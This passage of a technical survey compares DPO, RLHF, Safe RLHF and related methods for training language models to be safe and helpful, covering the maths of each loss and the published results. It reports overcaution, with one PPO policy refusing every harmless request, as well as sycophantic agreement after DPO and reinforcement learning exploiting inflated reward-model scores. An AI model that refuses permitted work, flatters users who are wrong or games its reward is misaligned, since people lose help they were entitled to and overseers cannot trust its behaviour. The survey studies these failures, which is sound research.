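The policy's own preference probability is $p = \sigma(u)$ with $u = s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)$, where $s_\theta$ is a quantity such as the log-likelihood of an answer. Training fits $p$ to $t$ by cross-entropy, a standard loss for comparing two probabilities:

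$$\mathcal{L} = -t \log p - (1-t)\log(1-p)$$

Since $dp/du = p(1-p)$, the derivative is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{du} = -t(1-p) + (1-t)p = p - t$$

Training pushes the two answers apart when $p$ is below $t$ and pulls them back together when $p$ is above $t$. The derivative is zero at $p = t$, where $u$ equals $\beta_r$ times the score gap. The gap between two finite scores is finite, so training stops at a finite margin. DPO corresponds to $t = 1$ with the implicit reward as $s_\theta$, so its factor, $p - 1$, never reaches zero.

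The target depends heavily on the coefficient $\beta_r$. Suppose the reward model scores the refusal 0.2 above the instructions. With $\beta_r = 10$, the target is 0.88 and training stops at $u = 2$. With $\beta_r = 0.1$, the target is 0.505 and training stops at $u = 0.02$, which is close to indifference. A policy that starts with $p = 0.73$ would learn to favour the refusal more strongly in the first case and less strongly in the second. The target can also reverse the annotator's preference. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 0.2 below the rejected one, $\beta_r = 10$ gives $t = 0.12$, and training favours the rejected answer.

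IPO sets a finite margin without a reward model. *C2-DPO* (2025) treats preference training as classification and shows that IPO amounts to using a squared loss with the same soft label, $\sigma(1/2) = 0.62$, for every pair. A reward model adds a different target for each pair, so that a clear case of harm can get a larger margin than a near-tie. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) warns that a policy fitted to soft labels by linear interpolation of the loss can match the preference data accurately and still concentrate on low-reward answers.

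Only the target is reward-level, so each update still moves the log-probabilities of two particular answers, and it can move them against the reward model's preference. Suppose $s_\theta$ is the plain log-likelihood, and a short refusal scores −15 while a long set of instructions scores −200. Then $p$ is almost exactly 1, so training towards a target of 0.88 makes the refusal less likely relative to the instructions. Measuring each answer against the reference model, as DPO does, avoids this problem at the start of training because $u$ begins at 0.

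Fisch and colleagues do measure against the reference model, and they use a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}} = \big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - m\big)^2$$

Here $m$ is the likelihood margin between the two answers. With $\beta_r = 1$ and implicit rewards, the cross-entropy loss has its minimum at the same margin, but the two losses behave differently when scores are far apart. If the reward gap is 6 and the margin has reached 3, the cross-entropy factor is −0.045, while the derivative of the squared loss is −6. Fisch and colleagues prove that minimising their loss gives the same policy as optimising the KL-regularised objective, provided that the data covers every prompt and answer, though real datasets fall far short of this. The proof works for any finite reward and does not need the Bradley-Terry model.

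The practical advantages are easier to obtain. Developers can score all the pairs once, in parallel, before training, and the policy doesn't need to generate answers during training. The pairs need no human labels because the reward model supplies the targets. The reward model can also be much larger than the policy, whereas DPO's implicit reward comes from the policy itself.

### A separate signal for harm

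A single score has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. Dai and colleagues had annotators judge the two separately, and trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. This made the labels more consistent, with annotators agreeing on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

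The cost model learns from comparisons and from a label $s$ for each answer, which is +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. If $y_+$ is the more harmful answer in a pair and $y_-$ the less harmful one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_+) - C(x,y_-)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_+ C(x,y_+)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_- C(x,y_-)\big)$$

The last two terms compare each answer with an imaginary one on the border between safe and harmful, whose cost is zero. A positive cost therefore marks an answer as harmful, and a negative cost marks it as safe. The sign of an ordinary reward score has no such meaning.

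Safe RLHF then maximises the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

where $d$ sets how strict the limit is. The algorithm turns the constraint into a penalty, $\lambda J_C$, and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ as training proceeds. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for multimodal models, gives the update as $\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \lambda_k J_C$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a $J_C$ of 2 raises the multiplier to 1.22, and a $J_C$ of −2 lowers it to 0.82. Training therefore concentrates on harm while the policy exceeds the limit, and on helpfulness once it complies.

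Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of Safe RLHF to Alpaca-7B, an early open model. On their evaluation prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human ratings of helpfulness also rose. Each round used new preference data, and later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so the constraint alone does not explain the improvement. A more direct test compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost. Very high and very low weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even moderate weights did worse than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4.

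The constraint applies only to the average cost. If nine answers have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of 15, the average is −0.3 and the policy satisfies the constraint with $d = 0$. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint for every answer, but replaced it with the average because reinforcement learning could not easily enforce the strict version.

Chittepu and colleagues address another gap, which is that Safe RLHF offers no guarantee that the finished policy meets even the average limit. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains against a pessimistic estimate of the cost, the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation. It then tests the trained policy on prompts held back from training. The test computes an upper bound on the average cost from $n$ answers:

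$$U = \bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar C$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the sample mean and standard deviation, and $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution. If $U$ is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. Take a limit of 0, a mean cost of −0.1, a standard deviation of 4 and $\delta = 0.1$. With 4,000 answers the bound is −0.02 and the policy passes. With 1,000 it is 0.06 and the policy fails, although its measured average is the same.

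Under the test's statistical assumptions, HC-RLHF returns a policy that breaks the limit with probability at most $\delta$. In 30 trials with a small Qwen model, no returned policy broke the limit. However, all 30 candidates passed the test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. In a single run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

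The guarantee covers the cost model's scores, but not its errors, on prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues also train their cost model on comparisons alone, without the two terms that Safe RLHF uses to set zero as the border between safe and harmful answers. A limit of zero therefore need not match that border.

Later papers handle the constraint in different ways. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a method that constrains the distribution of costs as well as the average. The paper's own method, LARA, balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer, without changing the model's weights.

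### Written rules and graded outputs

The clearest example of inspecting and repairing a reward model comes from OpenAI's published work. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) added human safety labels to their helpfulness data and trained a policy with PPO. The policy refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. They examined the reward model and found that it scored these refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, because the data had three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. This imbalance caused the problem even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. They added bad refusals to the comparisons for harmless requests, and the next policy no longer refused everything. Inspecting the scores made the repair simple, but they noticed the problem only after a full PPO run.

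Their alternative takes part of the reward from written rules. Researchers break the desired behaviour into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental towards the user". A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of an answer, and a weighted sum joins the ordinary reward:

$$R_{\mathrm{total}}(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

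Mu and colleagues fit only about 20 weights to synthetic answers ranked by the rules, so fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. They needed human labels for just 518 answers, to refine the grader's instructions. Before any reinforcement learning, they could check on held-out examples whether the total reward ranked a good refusal above both a rude refusal and harmful content. The helpfulness reward alone did not separate the three.

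Researchers on the team, who did not know which model had written which answer, then rated three policies:

| Reward used in training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the best balance, but the human labels gave the safest policy. In a separate experiment, adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety labels cut over-refusal by about 16 percentage points. The method depends on a capable grader, since the largest model judged the statements with 94% accuracy and the smallest with 44%. It is also harder to apply to qualities that people can't easily describe in clear rules, such as the quality of an essay.

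OpenAI later moved from rewarding correct refusals to grading the content of answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward they used for GPT-5, which multiplies helpfulness by safety:

$$r = h \cdot s, \qquad h, s \in [0,1]$$

Suppose the spying instructions get $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0$, a bare refusal gets $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, and a refusal with advice on raising the worry with the partner gets $h = 0.7$ and $s = 1$. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.7. A safety score of zero makes the reward zero however helpful the response is, whereas with a weighted sum, enough helpfulness could make up for harm. Minor violations get intermediate safety scores, so the penalty grows with severity.

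Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse, and found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. Both models went through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows the value of a better reward but does not compare reward-level with token-level training. *ALTSTEER* (2026) notes that researchers also use supervised fine-tuning to teach models to offer explanations and safe alternatives, which suggests that teaching this behaviour does not require a reward model.

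### More models and one judge

These methods require a lot of computation and tuning. Safe RLHF needs a cost model and the multiplier on top of PPO's extra networks, and Chittepu and colleagues point out that PPO's results are sensitive to the settings. Nguyen and colleagues, who argue for single-stage losses in *BSO*, object that every stage of this pipeline adds its own instabilities. SafeDPO's similar safety ratings suggest that the extra components are not always worthwhile. The offline loss avoids most of this computation and tuning, but developers still have to obtain a reward model and choose $\beta_r$.

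Reliance on a single learned model for reward scores is harder to fix with more computing power. Yang and colleagues take all their scores from one cost model, which Dai's group had trained on data from the same *PKU-SafeRLHF* project that supplied the policy's training pairs. If such a model scores one kind of harm wrongly, the error enters the target for every pair involving that harm. Reinforcement learning can also exploit such errors, as happened with the inflated helpfulness scores in Safe RLHF.

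Fisch and colleagues propose using several reward models to train a policy that improves on the reference model even under the least favourable of them. They tested this on Reddit summaries, using training sets in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the comparisons. They trained five reward models, each on a subset with a different length bias. Training on reward models gave results similar to DPO and IPO when the data was unbiased, and better results when it was biased. However, the researchers knew in advance which bias to vary, and developers usually do not. The method also needs at least one reward model to be roughly right, and if the reward models disagree about too much, the policy can hardly move away from the reference model.

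## The case that neither level is better in general

An explicit reward model helps only if it can represent what people prefer, and DPO has the same optimum as RLHF only if the policy can represent the best distribution over answers. Shi and colleagues work out what happens when one or both of these conditions fail, and when preference data is limited. Other experiments suggest that it also matters whether training uses new answers from the current policy.

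### Which network is too weak

Shi and colleagues first assume unlimited preference data and perfect training, so that any difference comes from what the networks can represent. They judge each finished policy by the KL-regularised goal, computed with the true reward. This gives four cases:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
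| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

The tie when both networks suffice follows from DPO's derivation, which gives the two methods the same optimum.

When only the policy is too weak, RLHF still learns the true reward, and then finds the best policy among those the network can represent. DPO finds the policy whose implicit rewards best fit the annotators' choices, which may be a different one. One of the paper's constructions makes this concrete. Suppose the text-message question has three possible answers: a short refusal, a refusal with advice, and the spying instructions. Their true rewards are 12, 12 and 0, $\beta$ is 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has one adjustable number, $x$, which must lie between −4 and 4. It gives the three answers probabilities proportional to

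$$e^{x/2}, \qquad e^{-x/2}, \qquad 1$$

This policy can make the instructions unlikely only by strongly favouring one refusal over the other. RLHF does this by moving $x$ to 4 (or −4), which cuts the probability of the instructions from 33% to 12% and raises the value of the goal from 8 to 9.9.

DPO stays at $x = 0$. Annotators split evenly between the two refusals, which favours giving both the same probability. Comparisons of the short refusal with the instructions push $x$ up, and comparisons of the other refusal with the instructions push it down equally. The policy therefore gives the spying instructions a third of the time, however large the reward gap. Online DPO also ends at $x = 0$ here, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its updates close to RLHF's. New samples change how often each comparison occurs, but the loss is still lower when the policy fits the comparisons better.

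Suppose instead that the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model must score the instructions halfway between the two refusals. The reward model that best fits the annotators' choices then gives all three answers the same score, so reinforcement learning has nothing to optimise and returns the reference model, which has a value of 8. DPO fits the choices exactly, almost never gives the instructions, and reaches a value of 11.6.

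If both networks are too weak, the result depends on how their limits compare. When the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward, RLHF and offline DPO fit the same function to the same data and end with the same policy. Online DPO can do better than both. For example, if the three true rewards are 24, 12 and 0 and both networks have the limits of the first example, RLHF and offline DPO stop near $x = 1.5$, with a value of 15.6, while online DPO reaches $x = 4$, with a value of 20.3. Comparisons between the weaker refusal and the instructions keep $x$ low in the fixed data. An online policy samples that pair less often as it comes to favour the best answer.

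When the networks' limits differ, either method can do better, and a more capable reward model does not always help. In one example, the reward model that best fits the choices scores the good answers 2 above the bad one, although the true gap is 1. RLHF then moves the policy further from the reference model than the true reward justifies, and does worse than DPO.

### Why the policy has more to learn

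The four cases do not say which weakness is more common. Shi and colleagues argue that it is usually the policy's, because a policy has to solve a harder problem than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a finished answer. The policy has to choose the first token, so it needs a value for every possible opening, and that value depends on what the reference model would write next:

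$$q^*(y_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{q^*(s)/\beta}\right]$$

Here $s$ is the next token, and at the last token $q^*$ equals the reward. If $\beta = 1$ and the reference model continues an opening equally often with a refusal worth 1 and with instructions worth 0, the opening has a value of 0.62. If the reference model continued with the refusal 90% of the time, the value would be 0.93, although the rewards are the same. The policy therefore has to learn values that depend on both the rewards and the reference model's probabilities.

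This matters most when data is limited. Shi and colleagues analyse a task with two-token answers, in which the first token's contribution to the reward depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. A reward model needs to find those $k$ coefficients. In the policy, the value of the second token mixes in, so nearly all $d$ coefficients can matter. With $n$ comparisons, the average squared error in the reward gap between paired answers is of order

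$$\frac{d}{n} \;\text{ for DPO}, \qquad \frac{k \log d}{n} \;\text{ for the reward model}$$

With $d = 10{,}000$, $k = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$, this gives 0.1 for DPO and about 0.0009 for the reward model, ignoring constants.

The real advantage is probably much smaller than this factor of about 100. The proof that DPO cannot do better than $d/n$ applies only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, or 100 million comparisons in this example. Reaching 0.0009 also requires a search over sets of features that is too slow for large problems, and the paper's efficient method guarantees only the square root of that error, about 0.03. With a billion comparisons, where the proof applies, DPO's error is of order 0.00001 and the efficient method guarantees only 0.0003, so the proved separation depends on the slow search.

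The advantage also depends on how many features matter. Shi and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues, who found that effective reward models used 4.2% to 7.5% of the available features. At 5%, $k$ is 500 and the advantage falls from about 100 times to about 2 times.

Their experiments agree with the theory, but on a small scale. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, on PKU-SafeRLHF data and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF outperformed online DPO when only the policy was weakened, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was. When both were weakened, RLHF did worse, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model.

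The setup favoured DPO in one respect, because the preference probabilities came directly from the true reward, even for new answers. A developer could get preferences for new answers only by paying annotators throughout training. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, an explicit reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data was scarce. None of these experiments measured resistance to attacks.

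### New answers or a fixed dataset

Most comparisons of RLHF and DPO also change where the answers come from. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that a large part of DPO's problem is its loss's reliance on answers in the dataset. Suppose the reference model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each and never gives a third. If the only training pair prefers the first answer to the second, a policy can minimise the DPO loss by giving the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90%. PPO samples from the policy, so the KL penalty would rule this out. The example uses a reference probability of zero, which DPO's derivation excludes, but in a simulation with eight possible answers, DPO similarly raised the probability of an answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

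Xu and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B on the Safe RLHF data. They measured helpfulness relative to Beaver, the model that Dai and colleagues had released, and used that group's reward and cost models as evaluators:

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO from a general fine-tuned model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
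| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from a general fine-tuned model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after fine-tuning on safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

In iterative DPO, the policy writes new answers before each round and a learned reward model picks the pairs. This closed the safety gap with PPO without changing the loss. DPO remained much less helpful than PPO, although the difference may be smaller than the scores suggest. Similar evaluators exaggerated the difference in helpfulness when Kim and colleagues compared SafeDPO with Safe RLHF.

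PPO's lead was much larger on programming contests, where test cases gave an almost perfect reward. It solved 22.4% of problems in one benchmark, against 15.2% for the fine-tuned model, 3.2% for iterative DPO and none for ordinary DPO. Shi and colleagues see such results as examples of their case where the reward is good and the policy is weak. But PPO's success depended heavily on its settings. On the introductory problems of another benchmark, a basic version of PPO cut the fine-tuned model's score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches and two other changes raised the score to 44.4%.

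*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) also compared the two methods, using the same base models and data for each. PPO scored an average of 2.3 points higher on safety but tended to score lower on truthfulness, by an average of 2.5 points.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss throughout and changed only whether the answers came from a fixed dataset (offline) or from the current policy (online). A preference model trained on the same dataset labelled the new answers. At the same KL divergence, online training generally did better on all four tasks. Peak performance differed less for harmlessness and general chat than for summaries and helpfulness.

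Neither the wider variety of online answers nor the poor quality of some offline ones explained the gap between online and offline training, and larger policies did not remove it. Offline policies were better at identifying which of two answers people preferred, but generated worse answers. Offline training did improve with a dataset of answers close to those of the starting policy.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, asked how recent the answers need to be. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and with GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. A program checked the answers to maths problems, and a reward model scored those to general requests. Even the offline version learned from the starting model's own answers:

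| Training | Maths problems solved (Math500) | Win rate (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, answers from a copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Updating the copy of the model that writes the answers made a bigger difference than replacing DPO with GRPO. On the maths problems, even updating it every 100 steps was enough. This is good evidence that a token-level loss can compete with reinforcement learning, but every run used a separate scorer, so the results don't show that developers can do without one. The study also did not test safety.

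*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) partly disagrees. It allows that offline methods could rival online ones in some settings once they correct DPO's defects. It also notes that many researchers who favour online training still recommend DPO in an online or iterative form.

### Checking an answer and writing one

The advantage of online training over DPO is puzzling when the reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than its training data, and sampling from the policy adds no human judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions the two methods produce equally good policies if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards.

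They then looked for the gap in a tightly controlled experiment on Reddit summaries. The policies and reward models started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same pairs. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Online DPO still won clearly with GPT-4o as the judge, and the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points as they varied the amount of preference data.

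Several common explanations did not fit the results. Both versions used the same loss, KL regularisation and number of training steps. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the explanation that extra samples make optimisation easier.

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation-verification gap, meaning that recognising a good answer takes a simpler function than writing one. Neural networks often learn simple functions from fewer examples. RLHF can therefore find a simple reward that fits the pairs, and then only has to consider policies that are optimal for such a reward. DPO has to search all policies with the same limited data.

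If this is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when checking is as hard as writing. Two experiments tested this. With summaries of only two words, online training raised the win rate by at most about 1 point. The other experiment used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. To predict that score, a reward model would have to know the human summary, and a policy that knew it could copy it. Online training gave no improvement in this experiment. A reward model much smaller than the policy was also about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy.

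These results support the hypothesis for summarisation, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully exclude other causes. It is less clear what the hypothesis implies for safety. A short refusal is easy to write, so an explicit reward model may add little when the policy only has to refuse. The small gap that Tang and colleagues found for harmlessness fits this, as does the success of iterative DPO on safety. However, the gap was also small for general chat, where good answers are not easy to write. A reward model is probably more useful when the policy must withhold dangerous details and still help with the rest of a request.

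### Recipes that use both

Developers can also run DPO and reinforcement learning one after the other, as the Allen Institute for AI does in its open models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These rewards come from checking the answer, for example against the known solution to a maths problem. This last stage brought consistent gains at both model sizes. The institute's Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models follow the same order.

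In *Olmo 3* (2025), more fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone lowered scores on every evaluation, while DPO on the same data raised performance, so the improvement depended on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. The researchers also ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from each of two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one fine-tuned and one further trained with DPO. The DPO version was the better starting point overall, but the fine-tuned version nearly caught up on AIME 2025, a maths competition on which DPO models were hard to improve further.

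These results show that a token-level stage can prepare a model for reinforcement learning. But the rewards came from a program that checks maths answers, which doesn't have to assess whether an answer is harmful, so we can't use the results to compare DPO with training on a learned reward model.

Problems from the DPO stage can also survive later reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured sycophantic agreement, in which a model sides with a user who is wrong. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. One part of the DPO data paired chosen answers from a large Qwen model with rejected answers from a very small one. Training on those pairs alone led to more sycophancy than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

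## Does a falling loss mean a safer model?

A falling DPO loss does not guarantee a safer model, because the loss depends only on how two log-probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training lowers the log-probability of the refusal by 5 and that of the spying instructions by 18. The margin is $0.1 \times (-5 + 18) = 1.3$, so the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.241, but the refusal is now about 148 times less likely than under the reference model.

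The lost probability must go to other answers, since the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. If the policy originally gave this refusal 30% of the time and these instructions 10% of the time, it now gives the refusal 0.2% of the time and the instructions almost never. Other answers have gained nearly 40 percentage points. The model is safer if those answers are refusals in different words and less safe if they are other ways of explaining the tracking app, but the loss is 0.241 in both cases.

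Few answers start with a probability as high as 30%, and a long answer is so improbable that making it less likely frees almost no probability for other answers. But training changes parameters that the network uses for every answer, so an update that makes one refusal less likely can also make thousands of its paraphrases less likely.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the loss on the dataset also falls. The paper calls it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

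### Why training "No" over "Never" can favour "Yes"

The simplest case is a pair of one-word answers. Before producing a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a vector, the hidden state $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary also has a vector, $W_z$. The token's score is the inner product of $h$ and $W_z$, and the model turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total.

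DPO widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected tokens. That gap is $\langle W_w - W_l,\, h\rangle$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $W_w$ and $W_l$ are the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. Moving $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$ widens the gap fastest, but it also changes the score of every other token whose output vector has a component in that direction.

Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates, with No = (1, −1), Never = (0.8, −1.5) and Yes = (1, 1). Training No over Never moves the hidden state along (1, −1) − (0.8, −1.5) = (0.2, 0.5). One full step in this direction changes the scores as follows:

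- Yes gains $1 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.5 = 0.7$.
- No loses 0.3, because $1 \times 0.2 - 1 \times 0.5 = -0.3$.
- Never loses 0.59, because $0.8 \times 0.2 - 1.5 \times 0.5 = -0.59$.

No has gained 0.29 on Never, as the loss requires, but Yes has gained on both. If these are the only three tokens and the hidden state starts at (3, −0.5), two steps change the probabilities like this:

| | No | Never | Yes |
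|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48% | 34% | 18% |
| After two steps | 24% | 10% | 66% |

The second coordinate here is roughly a scale from disagreement to agreement. No and Never are both on the negative side, with Never further out. Moving away from Never therefore means moving towards agreement, and subtracting one vector from the other mostly cancels what No and Never have in common.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. While the model trains on one such pair, the log-probability of any third token $z$ changes at a rate proportional to

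$$\langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l \rangle + c$$

where $c$ is the same for all third tokens. The tokens whose vectors point most nearly along $W_w - W_l$, or are longest in that direction, gain the most. The chosen token is more likely to lose probability when its vector is similar to the rejected one's, and when tokens that are already probable point along the difference.

They also split the difference vector into a part along the chosen token's vector and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles was larger for all six combinations of model and token pair. For No and Never in Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the part along No's vector had length 0.16 and the part at right angles had length 3.14. Training on this pair therefore pushes the hidden state almost entirely in a direction unrelated to No.

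The example above holds the token vectors fixed, but real training changes them too. Updating them adds a multiple of $h$ to $W_w$ and subtracts the same multiple from $W_l$. This raises the chosen token's score, lowers the rejected token's and leaves all others unchanged, so the chosen token can only become more likely. Razin and colleagues prove that displacement is impossible in the one-token case if the hidden state is fixed. Ren and Sutherland, who studied a model with a fixed hidden state, had suggested that displacement happens because pushing down the rejected answer moves probability to whatever is already most likely. The proof counts against this explanation, because in their setting the upward push on the chosen answer cancels that effect.

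### Measuring similarity between whole answers

With longer answers, the model passes through a different hidden state before each token. The theory then contains inner products between the hidden states of the chosen answer and those of the rejected one, and others among the chosen answer's own states. Each has a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that most of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they checked, so they set them all to 1. This gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

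$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w,\, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the chosen answer's tokens, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, in which case the theory predicts more displacement.

Suppose a refusal has $H_w = (2, 1)$. Pairing it with a second refusal that has $H_l = (4, 2.5)$ gives a score of $10.5 - 5 = 5.5$. Pairing it with spying instructions that have $H_l = (1, -1)$ gives $1 - 5 = -4$. The two refusals are therefore the riskier pair to train on.

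Longer answers add more vectors to the sum, and hidden states from different answers nearly always have a positive inner product (more than 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset). A pair with a long rejected answer therefore tends to score high. A length-normalised version uses averages instead of sums. If the chosen refusal has 10 tokens and each rejected answer has 20, the two scores become 0.0025 and −0.045.

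Computing CHES takes one pass through the data without any training. Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each set drawn from a different part of the CHES range. In both models, ranking the sets by CHES gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Chosen answers became much less likely in the sets with the highest scores and more likely in those with the lowest. OLMo-1B gave similar results on another preference dataset. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their final hidden states, did not predict displacement.

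The derivation treats every hidden state as a free parameter, although in a real network they all depend on the same weights, and it describes only the direction of change at one instant. The match with experiments suggests that these simplifications matter little for ranking pairs. However, CHES does not measure where the lost probability goes, and the theory gives no simple rule for this when answers are long. A high score therefore indicates a risk of displacement, but not whether the displacement will be benign.

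Razin and colleagues show that, for one-token answers, training on one preference pair can also lower the probability of the chosen answer in another, even when the two preferences do not conflict. Suppose one pair favours "No" and another, for a harmless request, favours "Sure" over "Maybe". If the model already assigns "Sure" a higher probability than "Maybe" on the first prompt, and has similar hidden states for both prompts, training on the second pair lowers the probability of "No" on the first prompt. A dataset that mixes refusals with helpful answers could plausibly have this effect on a larger scale.

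### One prompt and one token

Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to having many training examples or long answers, or to the fine-tuning stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They fine-tuned three models on the chosen tokens and then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt, repeating this with ten prompts for each token pair. The table gives the chosen token's average probability before its largest fall and after it:

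| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and variants of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" and variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
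| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" and variants of "sure" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability moved to other spellings of the chosen word, such as the same word in lower case or with a space before it. A reader would see these as the same answer, so a fall in the chosen token's probability from 0.99 to 0.03 was harmless. When the two tokens had similar meanings, some of the probability went to words with a different or opposite meaning. Results were similar for models that had skipped fine-tuning and for training with IPO.

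The harmful shifts were mostly brief. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 in probability on average after five training steps, but by step 25 the largest gain, 0.90, was for "no" with a leading space. In Gemma-2B, words such as "Yeah" were among the biggest early gainers in only a few of the ten runs. Without the initial fine-tuning, though, "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average in seven of ten Gemma runs. These experiments show that catastrophic displacement can happen in a very simple setting, but not that it lasts.

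### Refusal training that reduced refusals

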